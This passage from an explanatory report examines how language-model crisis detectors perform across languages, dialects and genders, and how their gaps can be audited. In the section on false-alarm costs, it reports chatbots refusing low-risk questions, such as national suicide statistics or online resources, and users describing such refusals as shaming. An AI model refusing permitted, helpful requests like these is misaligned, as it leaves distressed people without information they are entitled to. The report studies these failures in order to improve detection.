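Recall alone can mislead. The team also trained four smaller, older-style neural networks on the Arabic calls. After the full training, one labelled all 75 test calls as at risk and another labelled 74. Their recall was 100% and 97%, but they had learned almost nothing about who was at risk. A third did much the same after a shorter training run. The smallest Qwen model, also after a short run, labelled no calls as high risk.

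Training on real calls made a large difference. Without it, AceGPT 70B found none of the 18 high-risk calls in Arabic and only 5 of the 39 at-risk calls. A company using a general model without such training might get similarly poor results, though newer models would probably do better.

An assistant also has a harder task than these models did, because helpline operators ask callers about suicide, and many transcripts probably contain that question and the caller's answer. The sample included only calls of five to ten minutes, and the researchers did not measure the transcription software's error rate.

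### Can one method serve every language?

A developer could have a language model extract the signs of risk from what a person said and express them in any language, instead of translating everything. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models*, using recordings of 600 Chinese teenagers, half of whom were at risk according to a standard interview. The teenagers answered a question about coping with extreme distress, described a picture of a face and read a fable aloud.

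The method has three steps:

1. Speech recognition software turns the answers into Chinese text.
2. GPT-4o or Qwen-Plus, a model from Alibaba, summarises anything that might relate to suicidal thoughts, in either Chinese or English.
3. A smaller model trained on summaries in that language judges whether the teenager is at risk.

On the question about distress, a Chinese model's accuracy rose from 57% with the raw transcripts to 73% with GPT-4o's summaries, and an English model's rose from 55% with translated transcripts to 66% with English summaries. But these figures come from the development set, which researchers use to compare versions of a system. The team then combined the summaries with an analysis of the teenagers' voices and tested two of the systems on new teenagers.

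| System | Development accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese summaries and voice | 68% | 54% |
| English summaries and voice | 61% | 47% |
| Simpler baseline system | 56% | 61% |

Half of the teenagers were at risk, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and neither new system did much better. The test set had only about 100 people, so the baseline's lead could be due to chance, but the early gains did not hold up on the test set.

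Summaries can also change what a person meant. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a teenager said they cried and went to sleep when unhappy. The summary described this as coping with "extreme emotional distress", a phrase from the interviewer's question. A summary could also leave out an idiom that the model did not recognise, and the classifier would then be unable to detect it.

The experiment was also narrower than the method's name implies. All the teenagers spoke Chinese, and only the language of the summaries changed, so the study provides no evidence about teenagers who speak English or any other language.

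### The same message in two languages

The fairest comparison gives a model the same content in two languages. Xu and Hu (2026) did this in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, asking GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B to sort social media posts in English and Chinese into four levels of depression. Accuracy was similar in the two languages (45% in English and 43% in Chinese for GPT-4o), but both models underrated depression more often in Chinese. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3-32B, the counts were 46 and 17.

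The models seemed to apply a higher threshold to the Chinese versions, especially when depression was moderate or severe. A shortage of training text is an unlikely cause, because both models were trained on a great deal of Chinese. Xu and Hu suggest that Chinese text may reflect different attitudes to mental illness, since both models also tended to give more stigmatising answers to questionnaires in Chinese. Alternatively, translating the posts from English may have made them sound milder. The errors were in broadly the same direction with a second translation system, so a fault in one translator is less likely.

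Language may affect some models more than others. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two simulated people was more severely depressed. GPT-4o-mini was correct 95% of the time in English, 92% in Bengali, 88% in Hindi and 86% in Mandarin. A small Llama model fell from 84% in English to 45% in Bengali, which is no better than chance.

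*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models detected suicidal ideation in posts originally written in four languages other than English. It also measured how translating the posts into English and back affected the results. The table gives F1 scores when the models reasoned step by step.

| Language | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, translated and back | Ministral 8B, original |
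|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Thai | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

GPT-4o, now an old model, already did well in all four languages. Ministral, a small model from Mistral, did badly in all of them. A company that runs a large model for conversation and a small one for detection could therefore have an assistant that writes fluent Thai and a classifier that works poorly in Thai. We can't rank the languages by these scores, because each dataset had its own posts and labelling rules. The scores also combine misses with false alarms.

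### How assistants reply in other languages

Tests of whole conversations are rarer. In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had one AI model play distressed users in Mexican Spanish and a second model score the assistants' replies from 1 to 10. Some simulated users expressed suicidal ideation only through indirect local phrases, such as *ya no le veo sentido* ("I don't see the point any more").

One simulated user, a 35-year-old woman, insists that she is fine and just a little tired, but mentions in passing that she has not eaten for three days, has given her cat away and has cancelled therapy. To score well, an assistant has to respond to those details even though she denies being in crisis. It also has to suggest a Mexican helpline rather than an American one.

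The average scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were within 0.74 points of one another, but the main comparison used only one conversation for each of 19 measures. When Chacón Sartori repeated the same test five times, even the steadiest model's score on one crisis measure ranged from 2 to 10. The quality of the reply a user gets may therefore vary a lot from one attempt to the next. The study gives no recall figure and no comparison with English, so it can't establish a detection gap for Spanish speakers.

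For Hindi and Swahili, the available evidence concerns ordinary questions. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models' answers, as scored by an AI judge, were consistently worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese or Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some answers between Hindi and English. Answers first written in English still scored better after translation into Hindi than Hindi answers did after translation into English.

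Tone is a poor guide to whether an assistant has noticed a crisis. The Decoder reported an Anthropic analysis in which Claude was warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and more likely to question assumptions in English and Russian. A warm reply may comfort a Hindi speaker without addressing any danger.

No published test appears to report what share of suicidal messages in Hindi, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili a current assistant detects, or how that compares with English messages at the same level of risk.

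### Messages that mix languages

Many people mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a dataset of mixed Hindi and English, includes a sentence that begins "Kal mujhe ऑफिस जाना hai" ("I have to go to the office tomorrow") and continues, mostly in English, about traffic. The writer spells the English words "office" and "traffic" in Hindi script and several Hindi words in Roman letters. A list of English or Hindi words in their usual spelling would miss both.

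Safety researchers have mostly tested code-mixing on other kinds of harm. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work in which models handled identical content differently when the text mixed languages, and a study in which safety judgments changed sharply between translations into twelve Indian languages.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five moderation systems on hate speech in eleven languages, including Hindi written in Roman letters. The systems had to separate hateful messages from harmless ones that used similar words. They did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

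More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages widened. Detecting hate speech is a different task from detecting a crisis, and the models in Lebanon did far better than chance in Arabic after training on real calls. Still, a better model may not help every language equally. A user who writes in a mix of Hindi and English that they are worn out may be writing the kind of text that the detector handles worst.

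### What providers claim about languages

A list of supported languages is weak evidence that a system works in them. Sabadin and colleagues mention two guard models (models that screen text for harmful content) whose developers report coverage of 17 and 119 languages, but much of the non-English training data was machine-translated. Published false-alarm rates can also mislead, because a system that rarely flags anything in a language will raise few false alarms in it. In the hate speech test, a system could look fairest in a language it handled very badly.

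Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the models' output quality varies by language. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested responses to harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. *Section 8*, an outside summary of that model's system card, reports minimal differences between the languages. This is good evidence that the model refuses harmful requests similarly across languages, but the result combines many kinds of harm and doesn't measure whether the model noticed distress.

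The helpline directory behind Claude's banner covers more than 170 countries, but users see the banner only if Anthropic's classifier flags their conversation. If the classifier misses more people in one language, fewer speakers of that language will see the banner, however good the helplines in their country are.

The number of countries in the directory also doesn't show which languages the classifier and the helplines can handle. A Tamil speaker in Canada who writes in Tamil, for example, needs a classifier that understands Tamil and a Canadian helpline with someone who speaks it.

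## Would a more sensitive detector close the gaps, or only add false alarms?

Developers could make a detector flag messages more readily if it misses men, speakers of another dialect or people who mention only their sleep. But some language models already rate distress as more severe than people in the writer's own community do, so a more sensitive detector built on one of these models might mostly add flags for people who are not at risk.

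### Models that overrate distress

The best evidence of overrating comes from *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026), which collected 9,587 judgments from 321 people on 1,198 posts in Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. At least four insiders and at least four outsiders rated each post. Insiders belonged to the group the forum serves and knew where the post came from, while outsiders did not know its source.

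Raters judged whether each post showed no distress, mild distress, or moderate or worse distress. The top level included hopelessness, distress that disrupted daily life, and any thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The researchers combined the insiders' ratings into one label per post, then compared the labels with ratings from commercial models and from nine versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

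The open-weight models agreed with insiders 31–44% of the time when insiders saw no distress or mild distress, and most of the errors were overestimates. Agreement averaged 85% when insiders chose the top level. The outsiders' combined ratings were too high for 18% of posts and too low for 19%, so a lack of community context doesn't by itself explain why the models tended to overestimate distress.

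The researchers found most of the posts by searching for words about mental health and support, then screening the results with a language model. Emotional wording may lead a model to overrate a post, so they also checked 240 posts drawn at random before the search. The table shows how often models rated posts above or below the insiders' label. The open-weight models (the first three) are the versions trained to reason before answering.

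| Model | Too high, all posts | Too low, all posts | Too high, random posts | Too low, random posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 7B | 42.5% | 3.8% | 38.4% | 5.1% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 33.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.2% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% | 6.3% | 30.0% |

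Every model overrated fewer of the random posts than of the posts found by keyword search, so the search had inflated the rate of overrating. But Olmo-3, Ministral-3 and Gemini still rated random posts too high more often than too low, so the search was not the only cause. Claude Opus 4 more often rated them too low, underrating almost a third. A lower threshold might help a detector built on Claude Opus 4 but would make one built on Olmo-3 worse. All three commercial models now have successors, which may behave differently.

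The errors also varied by community. On average, the open-weight models overrated 40–42% of posts in the forums for women, non-binary people and veterans, but 27% in the men's forum. The men's forum had the highest share of underrated posts, at 12%. That fits the TalkLife finding that classifiers overlook more of the emotion in men's writing, although men may post about different things on the two sites.

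These results damage the case for sensitive detectors less than they seem to. The study measured distress, not suicide risk, and a model can overrate a person's distress without flagging a crisis. The insiders' labels also weren't a clinical standard. One veteran wrote about guilt over a disability rating and mentioned unwelcome thoughts of self-harm. Insiders labelled the post mild, although the written rules put any such thoughts in the top level. Qwen3's rating followed the rules, but the study counted it as an overestimate.

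Insiders often disagreed with one another too. GPT-5 matched the combined label slightly better than a typical insider did, with an F1 of 0.615 compared with 0.567.

### How can a model overreact and still miss people?

GPT-5's errors looked balanced overall, but it overrated about half of the posts in which insiders saw no distress and underrated 39% of those they placed in the top level. Some of this is due to the scale, since a rater can only err upwards at the bottom and downwards at the top. Still, moving GPT-5's threshold in either direction would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. When made to reason for longer, it overrated just as many of the milder posts and underrated more of the serious ones (47%).

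Two posts that Aquilina and colleagues describe show how false alarms and misses can arise. In one, a mother wrote that she was overwhelmed because her baby had what seemed to be a cold and wouldn't eat. Other mothers saw no distress, but the models' combined rating was moderate or worse. In the other, a father described with some humour how his autistic three-year-old daughter had woken her twin to summon their parents, and added that the implications terrified him. Other fathers rated his distress moderate or worse, while the models detected none. The models' ratings matched the outsiders' in both cases.

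The models' written reasoning suggests that their overestimates often depended on a single emotional phrase, though this reasoning may not reflect how they actually reached their ratings. One man who asked how others felt about having a high income but no family said he had "lost all hope", and two models put him in the top level largely because of those words. A detector that relies on such phrases will flag people who exaggerate and miss people who describe serious trouble as a joke or a practical problem. With a lower threshold, it would flag more people who exaggerate before it caught many of the people it had missed.

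A model can also recognise a crisis but misidentify its cause. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", to the start of otherwise unchanged posts. They tested six models on 1,154 posts expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 153 posts about loneliness with no suicidal content.

Each model's rate of recognising suicide risk differed by less than 2 percentage points between stated marginalised and majority identities. But some models attributed the distress to the writer's identity, even though the writer had never connected the two. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 4.6% of replies to marginalised writers in one dataset and 8.7% in the other, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. For immigrants, the figures were 14% and 34%. In one pair of replies, a model listed "financial worries" among the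 causes when the writer was White, but replaced them with "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant.

Such a guess may be correct, since discrimination does harm people's mental health, but a wrong guess could steer the conversation away from the rent the person was worried about. Guessing didn't reliably bring more relevant help either, as fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants included a resource for immigrants.

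Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, almost never blamed a writer's identity, but it recognised the suicide risk in only about half of the posts, compared with 96–98% for Gemini. A company that chose a model only because it rarely blamed identity could end up with one that misses far more people. The posts stated suicidal thoughts fairly openly, and adding "I'm Black" to a post doesn't change its dialect, so the equal recognition rates across identities don't show that detectors handle different ways of speaking equally well.

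### Lowering the threshold for one group

In the earlier bell-curve example, a shared threshold of 1 finds 84% of at-risk people in group A but only 62% in group B, whose scores average 1.3 instead of 2. The company could close the gap by lowering group B's threshold to 0.3, since Φ(1.3 − 0.3) is also 84%.

| Threshold | Recall, A | Recall, B | False-alarm rate, A | False-alarm rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
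| 1 for both groups | 84% | 62% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 for A, 0.3 for B | 84% | 84% | 16% | 38% |
| 0.3 for both groups | 96% | 84% | 38% | 38% |

Equalizing recall makes the false alarm rates unequal. Among people who are not at risk, those in group B become more than twice as likely as those in group A to be flagged. The company would also have to know or guess which group each user belongs to, for example by inferring their race from their dialect, and many users would object to that.

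Lowering the threshold for everybody avoids the guessing and halves the gap in recall, from 22 percentage points to 11. But at-risk people in group B would then be about 3.5 times as likely as those in group A to be missed, up from 2.4 times.

The false alarm problem is even worse because few people are at real risk. Suppose 150 of 100,000 people in group B are at risk. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.3 finds about 33 more of them and adds about 22,300 false alarms, or roughly 670 for each extra person found.

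Real detectors can do much better than this invented one, but many of their flags can still be wrong because few users are at risk. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians judged that 6 of 600 randomly chosen conversations with the mental health app Ash involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An AI judge flagged all 6 and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594, so just over half of its flags were correct. If only 0.15% of people were at risk, as in OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, about 15% of the same judge's flags would be correct. Its real recall could also be much lower than 100%, since the sample had only six true cases.

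The Ash study suggests that adding a second detector with different weaknesses could also catch more people. In a sample of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the app's separate classifier had missed. The conversational model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. However, clinicians reviewed only conversations that the AI judge had flagged, so they would not have seen any idiom of distress that all the systems missed. Most of the study's authors work for the company that makes Ash.

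### What does a false alarm cost?

The harm from 670 extra false alarms depends on what each one triggers. A helpline banner that the user can close takes a moment's attention, though someone who sees it too often may stop reading it. Referrals can also be unwelcome. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a disabled woman said that she avoids the US crisis line 988 because she fears for her privacy, and that a call could bring police to someone's door for a welfare check. Another participant, who lives ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided the advice was right.

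A refusal does more harm because it withholds something the user asked for, and it can keep help from the people it is meant to protect. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 RAND study in which Gemini would not give the number of Americans who die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT would not recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

Some newer models answer directly more often. *Beyond Simulations* repeated the RAND test and found that three GPT-5 models directly answered every question that clinicians rated very low risk. Gemini 3 Flash gave direct answers to these questions about half the time, and Ash only 5% of the time.

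Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Some users described refusals as shaming, or as the loss of a friend. One user mentioned that a single drink now makes him tired, and was told to see a doctor. He felt watched and wondered what the company would do with his words. A therapist warned that a person who already feels hopeless may conclude that even the AI doesn't want to help.

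Opinions of refusals were mixed, however. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news or on Reddit, so typical refusals may be less upsetting.

A mistaken notice to a relative is harder to undo than a mistaken banner or refusal because, even without a transcript, it discloses that self-harm came up in a private conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". Its Trusted Contact feature limits the damage because adults choose the contact and can remove that person at any time. A teenager with a linked account can't choose someone other than their parent to receive the notice, and might have good reason not to want that parent to know.

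A false alarm is most dangerous when it brings the police. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* quotes a 2025 statement in which OpenAI said it did not report self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. But EFF, a digital rights group, says that American schools that use software to monitor pupils' laptops often pass self-harm alerts to police officers who have no training in young people's mental health crises. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024) recounts how armed officers woke a 16-year-old girl and her family in the night because of a poem she had written years before, although she was not in danger.

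False alarms affect some groups more than others. Some school software has treated the words "gay", "lesbian" and "queer" as signs of risk, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022), so it could flag pupils for mentioning their identity. Police visits are also a greater threat to people whose communities have reason to fear the police. If group B were such a community, lowering its threshold for police alerts would find more of its members in crisis but send officers to far more who were safe.

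Companies can therefore most easily lower the threshold for gentle responses, such as a banner or a kind question, and they can do so for everyone. Notices to relatives need a higher threshold, which widens the gap in detection between group B and other users. Closing that gap requires a detector that recognizes distress in group B more accurately.

### Can training or prompting fix the detector?

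In the bell-curve example, a detector that scored at-risk people in group B at 2 on average, instead of 1.3, would find 84% of them without adding false alarms. Developers have tried to approach this result with broader training data, debiasing methods and prompts about the user's identity.

Training on broader data has had uneven results. Further training on oral histories and community writing barely reduced the false detection of anger in African American English. Training on real helpline calls in Lebanon improved detection far more. Unlike the oral histories, the calls were labelled for what the model had to detect. This suggests that developers need labelled examples from at-risk people in the groups their detectors miss, and those examples are much harder to collect than ordinary text.

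Aquilina and colleagues compared small versions of one model trained on different general text. The version trained without Reddit data labelled 99% of posts as mild distress. The version trained without computer code, which contains hardly any expressions of distress, did even worse, labelling 96% of posts as showing no distress. It can therefore be hard to predict what a model learns from a source, although even the version trained on everything performed poorly.

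Debiasing methods are meant to stop a model from using a person's group as a shortcut. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, used recordings of clinical interviews in which depression was more common among the women than the men. A model trained on them could learn to predict depression simply because the speaker was a woman. The researchers trained one part of their system to predict depression from gender alone and another to predict it from gender and voice together, then subtracted the first prediction from the second.

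In one of the two models tested, this raised the F1 for men from 0.582 to 0.654 and lowered it for women from 0.644 to 0.631. In the other, both scores rose by about 0.03. Discarding recordings until every group was the same size lowered the overall F1 of both models.

The correction also overshot. The first model had predicted depression 2.6 times as often for women as for men, although the rates in the test data were nearly equal. After the correction, it predicted depression about 1.4 times as often for men as for women. The test data contained only 47 people, including seven depressed men, so one or two people could account for much of the change. The method also requires data on each person's gender, and it removes a false clue without teaching the model any new signs of depression.

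Identity prompts need no new training. Aquilina and colleagues told the open-weight models which forum a post came from, asked them to judge it as a member would, and gave them examples that insiders had rated. The models overrated fewer posts in all six communities, and their total errors fell in five. But they also underrated more posts. The share of underrated posts rose from 8% to 17% in the women's forum and from 12% to 18% in the men's forum. Overrating in the men's forum fell only from 27% to 24%, so the prompt made the models less accurate there overall.

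Without the identity prompt, Qwen3 put the post from the veteran who mentioned thoughts of self-harm in the top level. With the prompt, it matched the post to an example about benefits paperwork and rated it as showing no distress. A detector told that veterans often talk this way could therefore miss veterans who need help.

### Asking instead of guessing

Some users and professionals in Tang and colleagues' study wanted assistants to find out more before reacting. One user suggested that the assistant say what it thinks the person means and ask whether that is right. A professional said clinicians assess suicidal thoughts in steps, asking about plans, intentions and past attempts, with their concern rising with each answer.

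Goel and colleagues developed instructions along these lines with a clinician and tested them on six models. Each model first sorted a post into one of three levels of concern. At the highest level, it had to give emergency contacts and ask whether the person was safe. At the middle level, it had to check on the person's safety directly, for example by asking about thoughts of ending their life. With these instructions, the models gave crisis resources in 93–100% of their replies to suicidal posts. Only 0.3% of replies in one dataset and 0.8% in the other blamed the writer's identity, and Llama 3.1 8B's refusals fell from about 14% to less than 1%.

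The instructions changed many things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the questions alone. Each test ended after one reply, so nobody answered the questions. The model also had to detect warning signs before its reply included a question. Posts at the lowest level, including those with only one sign such as loneliness, got no question about suicide. The user who wakes at three every morning and asks about magnesium would probably be at that level.

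Asking flagged users about suicidal thoughts can still find more at-risk people without adding false alarms, which a lower threshold alone can't do, because their answers provide new information. Suppose the detector in the bell-curve example uses a threshold of 0.3 for everyone, and the assistant responds to a flag only by asking about suicidal thoughts. If 80% of at-risk people say yes and 5% of the others do, the assistant identifies 76% of those at risk in group A and 67% in group B, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The original threshold of 1 identified 62% of those at risk in group B, with a false-alarm rate of 16%.

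This depends on people in both groups answering equally honestly. If only 60% of at-risk people in group B say yes, the assistant identifies 50% of them, fewer than before it started asking. One writer in the veterans' forum began a post by saying they were tough and not in crisis, then described a night of what might have been a heart attack or a spiral of post-traumatic stress. Outsiders rated the post mild, while fellow veterans rated it moderate or worse. An assistant that stopped assessing risk after reading "I'm fine" would miss that writer, so it needs to keep weighing what the person says afterwards.

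## How can a crisis detector be audited for these gaps?

An audit runs a detector on people or messages whose level of risk the auditors already know, then compares how many it catches in each group or way of speaking. Few of the studies so far have done this. Most had no independent measure of suicide risk, or gave one score for everybody. A full audit has six steps:

1. Choose the output to test: the banner, the reply or the escalation to another person.
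2. Define each case's level of risk independently of its wording.
3. Collect expressions of that risk from the communities concerned.
4. Ask clinicians and in-group readers to confirm that the expressions carry equal risk.
5. Run each message through the detector several times.
6. Compare recall and false alarms, with confidence intervals.

### Banner, reply or escalation?

Auditors have to test a banner through the consumer app, and the app's rules can distort the result. Claude's helpline banner, for example, doesn't reappear for about two hours. If one test message triggered the banner and auditors sent another from the same account within that time, the second would look like a miss whatever score the classifier gave it. They would need to use a fresh account for each message or wait about two hours after each banner.

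Replies are easier to collect, but auditors have to decide what counts as detection. They could record separately whether each reply mentions the distress, asks about the user's safety and names a crisis service. The results from Judd and colleagues showed that an audit counting only acknowledgments could find the opposite gap from one counting referrals.

Escalation is the hardest part to test. Every test message takes a reviewer's time away from messages about people in real danger, and a notice could frighten a relative. Auditors would need the company's agreement and a contact who knows about the test. They would also need records from each stage to find out where a notice was lost.

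### Setting the risk before the wording

Keyword searches miss implied distress, so auditors have to establish risk another way. With real people, they can use a structured interview such as the Columbia scale, which operators at the Lebanese helpline used. Before anyone writes a test message, clinicians can set the level of risk by describing a person, such as someone who lost a job last month, feels like a burden and has wished not to wake up, but has no plan.

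People from each community then write what such a person might type to an assistant. An audit needs many writers per community because one person's writing can't represent a whole dialect. Dunlap and McCoy found that models repeat stereotypes when they write African American English, which is a good reason not to have a chatbot write the messages, even though it could do so in minutes.

Checking that two messages carry equal risk requires both in-group readers, who know what a phrase means, and clinicians, who know how worrying that meaning is. Either group can misjudge a message alone. In-group readers in Aquilina's study rated a veteran's post as mild although it mentioned thoughts of self-harm, and a clinician unfamiliar with an idiom of distress might take it for small talk. One solution is for in-group readers to explain each message before the clinicians rate it.

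Each reader should see only one message from a pair, so that nobody can guess that the two are supposed to match. The auditors should decide in advance how far apart the ratings can be before they discard a pair. Outsiders' ratings shouldn't count toward that limit, because discarding the pairs that outsiders rate differently would remove the messages they misread, which a detector may misread too.

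Some messages can't go into a matched pair because their text doesn't show how much risk the writer is in. For example, no reader could confirm that a question about magnesium and early waking carries the same risk as a stated wish to be dead. For these messages, auditors can play a person who is at risk but mentions it only when asked, and record whether the assistant asks.

The audit also needs harmless messages in the same styles, including jokes and exaggeration. Without them, a detector that flagged everything would look perfect. One of the networks trained on the Lebanese calls reached 100% recall by flagging everything.

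### Why swapping "man" for "woman" tests something else

Many bias tests change only the identity stated in a message. For example, auditors might take the message "I am a man. No plans this weekend, same as ever," change "man" to "woman," and run the detector again. If it flags only one version, it is reacting to the stated gender.

But the second sentence is the same in both versions, so the test can't show how the detector handles differences in how men and women write. A detector could treat both versions identically and still miss more men than women, if more men don't state the feeling.

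A matched pair instead keeps the stated identity the same, or leaves it out, and changes the wording. Auditors can also combine the two tests by writing four versions of each message, pairing each of two wordings with each of two stated identities. The wording is the problem if recall falls with the indirect version whichever identity the message states, and the stated identity is the problem if recall falls only when the writer is "a man".

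Auditors should label each wording by the feature that changed, such as leaving out the feeling, rather than call one "male", since how directly people write varies widely among both men and women. They should measure separately how often each group writes that way.

### A worked audit with 500 pairs

Suppose auditors have 500 matched pairs of messages, each with one message in standard wording and one in a variant, such as a community's idiom. The detector flags 460 of the messages in standard wording and 420 of the variants.

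| | Variant flagged | Variant missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard flagged | 405 | 55 | 460 |
| Standard missed | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

Recall is 92% for the standard wording and 84% for the variant. The detector therefore misses the variant twice as often (80 times compared with 40), even though both recall figures may sound good.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 430 pairs in which the detector treated both messages alike, because they give no information about which wording is harder. That leaves 70 pairs. If wording made no difference, about 35 would go each way, but the detector caught only the standard wording in 55 and only the variant in 15. The statistic is the squared difference between these two numbers divided by their sum:

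(55 − 15)² / (55 + 15) = 1,600 / 70 ≈ 22.9

The test statistic of 22.9 is well above 3.84, the threshold for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in 100,000 audits. The gap is almost certainly real, but its size is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 11.2 percentage points.

An 8-point recall gap between two wordings can produce a much smaller gap between groups of people, because each group uses both wordings. Suppose 60% of at-risk men and 30% of at-risk women use the variant. Recall would be 0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 84 = 87.2% for men and 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 84 = 89.6% for women, a gap of 2.4 points. A company that compared only men with women might dismiss that gap as noise, even though recall would be 8 points lower for people who used the variant.

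The harmless pairs help to explain a gap. If the detector flags the variant less often in both the risky and the harmless pairs, it is probably scoring the variant lower overall, and a different threshold might help. If it flags the variant less often in the risky pairs but more often in the harmless ones, it is worse at telling risky messages from harmless ones when they are written that way, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

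Measuring false alarms takes more messages than measuring recall. A detector that flagged none of 500 harmless messages could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 0.6%, or 600 false flags for every 100,000 people not at risk.

### What repeated trials can and can't add

A classifier usually gives the same text the same score, so testing each message once may be enough. Assistants' replies to the same message vary more, as Chacón Sartori's repeated Spanish test showed, so auditors who test each message only once could mistake random variation for a gap.

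Sending a detector the same message repeatedly doesn't add new cases to an audit. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a study of how personas and language affect the cultural values in an AI system's answers, found that repeated calls returned nearly identical answers. It therefore treated its 12 matched profiles as the sample, however many times it had queried each one. It calculated confidence intervals with a bootstrap, recalculating the result for 4,000 samples drawn at random from those profiles, in which a profile could appear more than once or not at all.

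The same rule applies to the 500 pairs. If auditors ran each pair ten times and treated the results as 5,000 independent pairs, the confidence interval would shrink from 4.8–11.2 points to about 7–9, but much of that added precision would be false. They should average each message's ten runs before comparing the pairs. If 25 people each wrote 20 pairs, auditors should resample the writers as well, because one person's messages tend to resemble each other.

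Auditors who test 20 variants at the 5% level should expect one "significant" gap by chance alone. They can guard against this by naming their main comparisons in advance or by retesting any surprising result on new messages.

### How many real users would it take?

Matched pairs test wording, but they can't show how often a detector misses real people. To measure that, auditors have to compare separate groups of users, which requires much larger samples.

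Suppose true recall is 90% in one group and 80% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, auditors need this many at-risk people in each group:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.8 and p̄ is their average, 0.85. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The answer is 199.

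Finding 199 at-risk people per group is the difficult part. If 0.15% of users are at risk, as OpenAI estimates, auditors would need 199 / 0.0015, or about 133,000, randomly chosen users per group. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 95% recall versus 90%, would take 435 at-risk people per group, or 290,000 users.

Auditors would also have to work out which of those users were at risk without relying on the detector, since its flags would leave out the misses. Reading the unflagged conversations would be very slow. In the earlier example, a good detector screened 100,000 conversations and left 15 misses among about 98,900 unflagged ones, so a reader would go through roughly 6,600 conversations for each miss and might still not recognise it.

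Auditors can recruit far fewer people if they go through clinics. If 15% of a clinic's patients are at risk, auditors need about 1,330 per group instead of 133,000, and a structured interview can establish each person's risk. But all of these patients have already sought care. Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never do, and people who find distress hard to name may be over-represented among those who don't.

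### VERA-MH and its simulated users

Auditors can avoid recruiting anyone by simulating the users. VERA-MH, the test that Rein and colleagues cited, does this for suicide risk. Researchers at Spring Health, a mental health care company, built it and released the code. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe how it works:

1. A language model plays a user by following one of 100 personas. Thirty have high suicide risk, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none. Other traits, such as age, gender, isolation and how readily the person discloses suicidal thoughts, are spread at random across these levels.
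2. The chatbot under test talks with the simulated user for up to 30 turns. The recommended setting is two conversations per persona.
3. A second language model judges each conversation by working through up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no.

The judge rates whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and stayed within the limits of an AI. A missed sign of risk counts as "high potential for harm", while a false alarm is only "suboptimal".

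Testing one chatbot with VERA-MH costs around $220, so a company could repeat the test with every new model. But VERA-MH works through the API and evaluates only the text of the replies, so it can't test banners or escalation. Belli and colleagues also warn against using the detection rating alone to measure accuracy.

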